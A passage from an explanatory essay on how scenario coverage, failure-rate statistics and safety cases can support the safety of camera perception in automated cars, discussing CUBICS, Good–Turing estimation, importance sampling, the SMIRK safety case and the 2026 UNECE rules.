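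Finding the weights is difficult. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports that existing traffic, crash and weather records need a new kind of analysis before they can show how often triggering conditions occur, and that dependencies between conditions are a further problem. For example, if 1% of encounters are in fog and 20% are at night, multiplying the two gives 0.2% for fog at night, but the true figure is 0.5% if half of the encounters in fog are at night. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) varies the inputs of a similar model to find which ones matter. Some had only minor effects, so a team could focus on measuring the others.

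### CUBICS: one estimate per situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) turns this kind of calculation into a method for updating a component's estimated performance as data arrive. It divides the ODD into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and counts successes r and failures s in each. The estimated success rate, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), starts at 50% and moves towards the observed share of successes. The uncertainty, u = 2/(r + s + 2), starts at 1 and shrinks with every observation. If the car estimates an 80% chance that it is in fog and a 20% chance that it is in clear weather, a miss adds 0.8 to the failures in fog and 0.2 to those in clear weather. The method then combines the estimates for all situations, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

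Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 cycles with known failure rates, and the estimates converged on them. This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. They then trained the detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K and counted the pedestrians it found in the validation images:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
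| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled recall does not show how poorly the detector did in fog. Herd and colleagues judge the detector too favorably when they use the fog row as an example of recall that looks adequate but is based on too little data. If the 22 pedestrians were independent, a 95% interval for recall would run from about 8% to 45%, entirely below the recall in clear weather. However, several of them may have been in the same image, in which case there is less evidence than the count suggests.

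Combining the situations gives the same average recall as pooling, but 21 times the uncertainty. Herd and colleagues see this as correcting an overconfident pooled estimate. Much of the increase probably comes from dividing the data into situations. If ten situations have 100 observations each, u is about 0.02 for each situation and for their weighted average, but 0.002 when all 1,000 observations are pooled. If the images are a random sample of future driving, the pooled average isn't overconfident. The larger figure is more useful as a warning that the mix of situations may change.

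With very few observations, the estimate depends mostly on the starting value. The validation images contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates recall there at 33%, with a u of 0.67, so more data is needed. A realistic ODD with dozens of weather, light and road variables would have many combinations with this little data. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that misses may cluster within a situation, for instance among people in dark clothing at night. They add that the method assumes a fixed failure rate and can't account for situations nobody has defined.

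### What has never been seen

The sum by condition has no term for types of encounter that are missing from the data. Good–Turing estimation, a method from 1953, estimates how common they are together:

share of encounters that belong to unseen types ≈ (types seen exactly once)/n.

If 40 types occur exactly once in 10,000 encounters, the estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new type is 0.4%. This is because 40 of the 10,000 encounters are of a type that doesn't occur among the other 9,999. A new encounter should be of a new type about as often, provided it comes from the same kind of driving and the encounters are independent. Recording the same odd situation three times in a row would turn a type seen once into one seen three times and make the estimate too low.

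The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If the only types are "fog" and "no fog", a large data set contains both many times and the estimate is zero. If every detail counts, each encounter is unique and the estimate is 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with data from wearable motion sensors, and extends the idea from unseen types to sparse ones, which have too few examples, such as fewer than five. When types were defined by sensor tilt and intensity of movement as well as by activity, the number of observed types rose from 14 to 78 and the share of data in sparse types also increased. That share reached about 95% with still finer definitions. The paper presents this as a Good–Turing method, but its results were calculated from the observed shares alone, which count an unseen type as zero.

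Good–Turing estimation uses only counts, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen types are. The unseen 0.4% could be oddly painted lorries that the detector finds easily or objects that it always misses, so it could add anywhere from 0 to 40 failures per 10,000 encounters to the total. The upper end is far above anything in the fog example. Pal and colleagues define a version that weights each type by its risk, but users have to supply the weights, and they can't measure the risk of a type that has never occurred.

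Many types of hazard, each very rare, can together be common. Suppose there are 10,000 hazardous types, each occurring once in a million encounters. Together they make up 1% of all encounters, but finding and fixing one type removes only a ten-thousandth of that 1%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that when triggering events are distributed this way, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may cost too much, even if all the evidence on known hazards looks good.

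### Sampling rare cases on purpose

A team can also estimate failure rates for known conditions in a simulator, but random sampling is inefficient. According to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019), estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 with a relative error of 1% takes ten million runs. Importance sampling draws rare cases more often and corrects for this by weighting each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the real probability of the simulated case x and q(x) is the probability of drawing it in the simulation.

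Suppose fog makes up 1% of real encounters but half of 10,000 simulated ones. A failure in fog then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a failure outside fog 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the detector fails 100 times in fog and once outside it, the estimated failure rate is

(100 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98)/10,000 ≈ 0.0004.

The single failure outside fog counts as much as the hundred in fog combined, so with this q the result depends heavily on one run. A better q would reduce the variation, but *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) notes that choosing the best q requires knowing the probability that the team wants to estimate. The program must also be able to draw every case in which an accident can occur, as *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states. If it never draws snow, the estimate omits failures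 in snow.

The estimate depends on p(x) being right. If fog actually makes up 2% of encounters, the same simulated failures give a rate of 0.0006. Errors in the simulator are worse because reweighting can't correct them. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026), a mathematical paper unrelated to driving, separates the error of such estimates into sampling error and bias from using an approximate model. More runs reduce only the sampling error.

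*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) searches for rare failures in the driving software of a commercial truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while a program adds errors to the position that the truck perceives. One method uses reinforcement learning to find errors that cause a collision, and another trains a generative model on the errors that bring the vehicles closest together.

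| How the program chose the errors | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the noise model | 2,000 | 0% |
| Generative model | 300 | 3.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 300 | 94.6% |

The collision-free random runs put an upper limit of 0.15% on the collision rate under this noise model. The other two percentages measure how well the searches work, not how often the truck would crash, because Warner and colleagues did not convert them into a probability. Reinforcement learning kept finding much the same failure, with errors that are very improbable under the noise model. The generative model found more varied collisions, which required much more probable errors. By the researchers' braking criterion, four of its nine collisions were unavoidable and five were failures of the planning software.

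Warner and colleagues assumed their noise model instead of measuring it. They treat it as an upper bound and argue that a sensor whose noise stays within that bound should be at least as safe as the simulated one. But the model only shifts the position of a vehicle the truck has already detected, so it can't represent a car that is missing from the object list for several seconds, like the grey car in fog.

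## Whether scenario coverage can support a safety argument

A low failure rate in tests doesn't by itself show that a car is safe enough to sell. Someone also has to explain, in a form that a reviewer can check, why the results apply to real roads. The usual form is a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

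### Writing the argument down

Engineers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram holds a strategy for splitting the claim into smaller ones, and a circle holds the evidence for a claim that needs no further splitting. Other shapes hold the context and the assumptions. A small argument about the grey car in fog, with illustrative numbers, could look like this as a table:

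| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim 1 | in daytime fog with 100 m of visibility, the car hits at most 1 in 100 stationary cars in its lane |
| Context | the ODD limits speed in such fog to 17 m/s |
| Strategy | split claim 1 into what the detector, the brakes and the degradation monitor have to do |
| Claim 2 | the detector reports the stationary car from at least 38 m away in 99 of 100 encounters |
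| Evidence for claim 2 | 300 independent encounters without a late report |
| Claim 3 | from 17 m/s, the car stops within 38 m of the first report |
| Evidence for claim 3 | braking tests on a wet track |
| Claim 4 | the monitor recognises the fog early enough for the car to slow to 17 m/s |
| Evidence for claim 4 | recorded drives into fog banks |
| Assumption | the 300 encounters are typical of fog and stationary cars on real roads |

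This layout makes a mistake in the argument visible. Claim 2 allows a late report in 1 encounter in 100, which is the entire failure rate that claim 1 allows, so the argument works only if the brakes and the monitor never fail. The team has to relax claim 1 or test the detector more. A reviewer can also see from the notation that the argument depends on the assumption, but not whether the assumption is true.

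### SMIRK, a published safety case

Car makers rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the learned component of SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They followed a draft of ISO 21448 to find the hazards and set requirements. They then used AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning, which prescribes 34 documents, data sets and other items in six stages.

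SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately as small as possible. It covers driving at up to 70 km/h on single-lane country roads, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead and no dirt on the sensors. It assumes no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands upright or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Fog, rain, snow and darkness are outside the ODD.

A radar first looks for objects that the car would hit within 4 seconds. A YOLOv5 detector then searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training images, and the car brakes only if it does. This check is meant to prevent "ghost braking" for other objects, which the simulator represents with simple shapes such as cones and cubes.

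The developers trained the detector on three simulated adults and verified it on three other figures: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. The table shows the results for the 208,884 verification images, restricted to the distances in the requirements:

| Requirement | Limit in the test | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
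| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences within 80 m with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Except in the last row, the percentages are out of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so the first two rows don't add up to 100%.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but this is doubtful for the last row. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the test used a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, so SMIRK passed the test but did not meet the requirement as written.

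The anomaly detector also does more harm than the percentages indicate. It removed most of the false detections, but raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. The construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses, which the average over three figures does not show. A component that rejects unfamiliar objects can evidently also reject a person who looks unfamiliar.

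For the tests of the complete SMIRK system, six factors such as the pedestrian's appearance and direction gave 2,430 combinations, which the developers reduced to 25 scenarios. They describe these as covering every pair of values, but six appearances and five walking directions already form 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios can't include them all. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23.

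One of the other two was the only scenario in which the pedestrian came straight towards the car. The pedestrian ran from 20 m away while the car was travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. Immediate braking at 8 m/s² would have reduced this to about 3 m/s, so the brakes or the simulation seem to be at fault, not the detector. The test still passed because it required only that SMIRK start to brake.

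Borg and colleagues acknowledge many of the gaps. SMIRK detected only 78% of partly hidden pedestrians. Its anomaly detector was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 m away. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The simulated scenery barely varied except for the clouds, so SMIRK had little chance to mistake something else for a person.

An early version of the anomaly detector examined the whole image and showed promise in recognising heavy fog or nightfall, but it couldn't reject the simple shapes. The final version examines only the area around a detected pedestrian. If fog hides the pedestrian from the pedestrian detector, the anomaly detector has no area to examine and gives no warning.

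### The six premises

SMIRK's safety case shows that a system meets its requirements in a simulator. A manufacturer that wants to argue from scenario coverage to safety on real roads needs more than that, and its argument can be written as six premises and a conclusion:

1. The scenario classes together exhaust the ODD.
2. The team knows the exposure of each class.
3. The tests within each class represent it.
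4. The measured failure rates are low enough.
5. The evidence holds for the network in the cars.
6. The team has linked component errors correctly to harm.

Therefore, the residual risk is acceptable.

All six have to be true. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the probability that they all are could be as low as 70%.

### Premise 1: the classes exhaust the ODD

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, wrote a safety case for SimLingo, a simulated driving system that takes instructions in words. They split the claims about instructions into nine scenarios, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They chose these as things a vehicle normally does, but they don't show that the list is complete. A team can make any list complete by adding an "everything else" class, but it then has no way to know that class's exposure or to choose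 representative tests for it, so premises 2 and 3 fail instead.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such unlisted events could dominate the risk. He is concerned about a heavy tail, meaning a very large number of rare hazards, like the 10,000 types in the earlier example that together make up 1% of encounters. A heavy tail undermines the usual practice of repeatedly driving, finding a failure and fixing it.

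In 10,000 encounters, a team would find only about 100 of those types. Even if it fixed them all, the rest would still make up 0.99% of encounters. If ten types made up the same 1%, the same amount of driving would almost certainly reveal all ten. With a heavy tail, more driving of this kind barely helps, and almost all the remaining risk is outside the team's list of classes, even though the team may have tested every class on it.

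This calculation assumes that each fix deals with only one type. If each also dealt with 99 related types, the share would fall to about 0.37%. A vehicle can also handle a surprise without recognising it. A radar can detect a solid object in the lane without identifying it as a sofa, and a car can slow down whenever its camera image looks unfamiliar. These measures reduce the danger from rare surprises without anyone having to list them.

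It is hard to predict whether one fix to a neural network will also help with related types, and SMIRK's treatment of the construction worker shows that a reaction to unfamiliar images can itself be hazardous. Nobody knows how heavy the tail is for camera perception in bad weather. Tests of listed scenarios can't measure it, because they include only what someone has thought of. Premise 1 therefore remains an assumption that only driving on real roads can test.

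### Premise 2: the team knows the exposure

Even simple exposure figures are hard to find. Borg and colleagues cite Swedish statistics in which people under 20 make up 23% of the population, 27% of pedestrians in accidents with vehicles and 12% of those killed. None of these figures is the share of under-20s among the pedestrians a car encounters. For a combination such as a child in a dark coat in fog, there may be no statistics. Exposure also changes when drivers use the system on roads they used to avoid.

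A team can avoid having to know how often each class occurs by showing that the failure rate is acceptable in every class. If the rate is below 1 in 10,000 in every class, it is below 1 in 10,000 overall, whatever the mix. Showing this takes about 30,000 independent encounters per class without a failure, which is feasible for a few broad classes but not for thousands of narrow ones. A broad class such as "fog", however, includes both thin and dense fog, and the team still has to know how often each occurs to test them in the right proportions.

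Cautious upper estimates of exposure are probably good enough for common conditions. The team can only guess at exposure to rare combinations of conditions, so it should state in the safety case how much the result would change if the guess were wrong by a factor of ten.

### Premise 3: the tests represent each class

A network can fail on some images of a class and not on others, so it matters how the team chooses its test cases. Engineers who write test scenarios tend to choose clear-cut ones. Simulated tests are also doubtful evidence, because results can differ between simulators, as Borg and colleagues found in earlier work when they ran very similar scenarios in two of them.

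Random sampling solves much of this problem. If a team draws its test cases at random from recorded drives in fog, each image feature will turn up about as often as it does in fog generally, so the team doesn't need to know which features matter to the network.

The method needs enough recordings from the places and seasons in which the cars will drive. It works for ordinary fog in a large fleet's home region. However, a fleet may encounter dense fog at night only a few times, and a safety claim about those conditions then depends mainly on an engineer's judgement that the simulation is realistic.

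### Premise 4: the failure rates are low enough

A team cannot test enough to demonstrate very low failure rates for every class, and it also has to define what failure rate is acceptable. SMIRK's developers took their requirement of 93% correct detections from an example in the AMLAS guidance, rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of injuries, and confirmed that the system could meet it.

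Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles for setting acceptance criteria under ISO 21448. The first requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. "Positive risk balance" requires its benefits to outweigh any new risks. "As low as reasonably practicable" means reducing the risk until reducing it further would cost far more than it is worth. "Minimal endogenous mortality" requires the added risk to be small compared with the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. The last two involve no comparison with a human driver, although Abbaspour and colleagues write that these principles keep the risk no greater than that of a competent one.

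A manufacturer can use one of these principles to set a limit for each class, and rely on a second sensor or a lower speed where tests can't show that the camera meets that limit. But the principles can conflict. For example, a system that prevents 100 deaths in clear weather and causes 10 new ones in fog has a positive risk balance but makes driving in fog more dangerous, and testing can't establish whether that is acceptable.

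### Premise 5: the evidence holds for the network in the cars

Compression changes the network before launch, and updates may change it every few months afterwards. If each version needed 30,000 new encounters, a manufacturer that released monthly updates would need 360,000 a year.

A team can replay recorded encounters through each new version of the network, which takes computing time but no driving. But if developers repeatedly choose the version that does best on the same recordings, they gradually fit the network to them, and the recordings become less reliable as a test. AMLAS therefore requires verification data that have not influenced the training in any way, so the team needs a steady supply of new recordings that the developers don't see.

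SMIRK's developers avoided most of these difficulties because they tested it in the simulator it was built for. For a real vehicle, they expect the data and deployment stages to change the most. They would also have to rewrite the software, since they consider Python a poor choice for a safety-critical system.

### Premise 6: component errors and harm

Detection scores alone can make a car look more or less dangerous than it is. Many of SMIRK's false detections were real pedestrians with a badly placed bounding box, so braking for them would have been right. In the two collisions, however, the detector worked perfectly.

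Teams can avoid the difficulty by assuming that every late detection causes a crash. This requires no model of the vehicle, but it exaggerates the risk of missed objects because many late detections do no harm. It doesn't work for false detections, whose harm depends on how closely another vehicle is following. Simulations of the whole vehicle give a better estimate if the simulated perception errors last as long as those on real roads.

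The driver is the least certain part of the safety argument for a Level 2 car, because nobody can predict from camera tests how attentive drivers will be after months of uneventful trips.

### What the standards ask for

Coverage alone does not satisfy any of the three main standards. Scenario tests suit the known hazardous scenarios of ISO 21448, but the standard also requires an assessment of how likely the car is to meet unknown ones, which coverage of known scenarios cannot measure. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how a team can translate an acceptance criterion into targets for each class of scenario, including required levels of coverage and statistical confidence. The acceptance decision still depends on the residual risk.

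ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI components, including an assurance argument that covers the component's whole life, from its safety requirements, data and training to testing and monitoring in use. A team that had tested every scenario class but couldn't explain where its training images came from would not have made that argument.

UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case for the complete autonomous product. It lists topics the safety case has to address and requires independent assessment, but it doesn't set a pass mark for a detector or prescribe a number of test kilometres. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the cars are in use. For claim 2 in the fog example, an indicator could be how often the radar reports a stationary car that the camera has not reported by 38 m.

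### UN and EU rules

The UN's rules also require a safety case. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. They come in two texts because some countries approve vehicle types before sale and others, such as the United States, don't. Manufacturers have to run a safety management system, monitor the vehicles in use and show that their system poses no unreasonable safety risk.

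According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests. Scenario testing is still compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises one of the texts as requiring tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. A June 2026 proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool, which bears directly on premise 3.

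electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the required level of safety is at least that of an attentive and competent human driver. This is stricter than matching the average crash rate, because crash statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is also harder to measure, because nobody records how far attentive drivers travel between crashes. A guidance document is meant to help interpret the rules, but delegates were still discussing a revised version in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

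The rules do not cover assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so they don't apply to a supervised system like Tesla's FSD. They also don't automatically allow driverless vehicles onto public roads. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

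The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, list a minimum set of traffic scenarios, and manufacturers are expected to add others that their ODD requires. The rules combine these scenarios with an audit of the safety management system, physical tests, checks on the credibility of simulations and reports from vehicles in use. They also give one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative acceptance criterion. Demonstrating this rate by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or about 3,400 vehicles driving continuously for a year. The EU's AI Act leaves the detailed requirements for vehicles largely to this type-approval law.

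### How much weight coverage can bear

A team that relies mainly on coverage can finish the tests before anyone is at risk, repeat them after each change and show a regulator exactly what it has done. For a shuttle in a fenced depot, where someone can list nearly everything that moves, the six premises may be close enough to the truth. On public roads in bad weather, the first two premises are the weakest, and running more of the same tests doesn't strengthen them.

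The standards and the UN rules treat coverage as one kind of evidence among several. Koopman takes a similar view in the paper on positive trust balance. It proposes that a manufacturer base its decision to launch on a practicable amount of testing, sound engineering and a good safety culture, and commit to learning from the vehicles in use. Field data can reveal scenarios missing from the list and show how often each class occurs in practice. They also come from the network installed in the cars.

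But field data can omit perception failures that cause no incident. If a camera misses a stationary car in the next lane and nothing happens, the vehicle records an ordinary drive, and only a second sensor or a later review of the images can reveal the miss. Even collisions can go uncounted, as may have happened in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla. Field data also arrive only after the cars are on the road, when other people already bear the risk. This approach is therefore responsible only if the first cars drive under tight limits, which the manufacturer loosens as evidence accumulates.

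Sceptics doubt that any argument can establish that a learned component is safe. Lee and colleagues explain the basis for this doubt, though they write about AI in general. Traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications, known failure modes and predictable components, but a large neural network has no full specification and nobody can trace how it reaches its output. Borg and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Willers and colleagues, in which they call it an open question how to decide that a safety case has dealt sufficiently with a given weakness of a network. The companies that worked on SMIRK were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, even though the system exists only in a simulator.

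Lee and colleagues themselves conclude that safety cases for AI need a different form, with more statistical reasoning and continual updates. The sceptics' objection also applies partly to any system on public roads, because developers of hand-written software can't list every unexpected situation and nobody can fully specify how a human driver recognises a pedestrian.

The objection is strongest when safety depends entirely on the network, as it does for a camera-only car at 25 m/s in fog. A safety case can avoid the objection by relying less on the network. A shuttle that travels at 5 m/s, reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 m/s² stops within 7 m. A simple distance sensor can detect obstacles within that distance even in dense fog, so the argument that the shuttle stops for a parked car does not depend on the camera.
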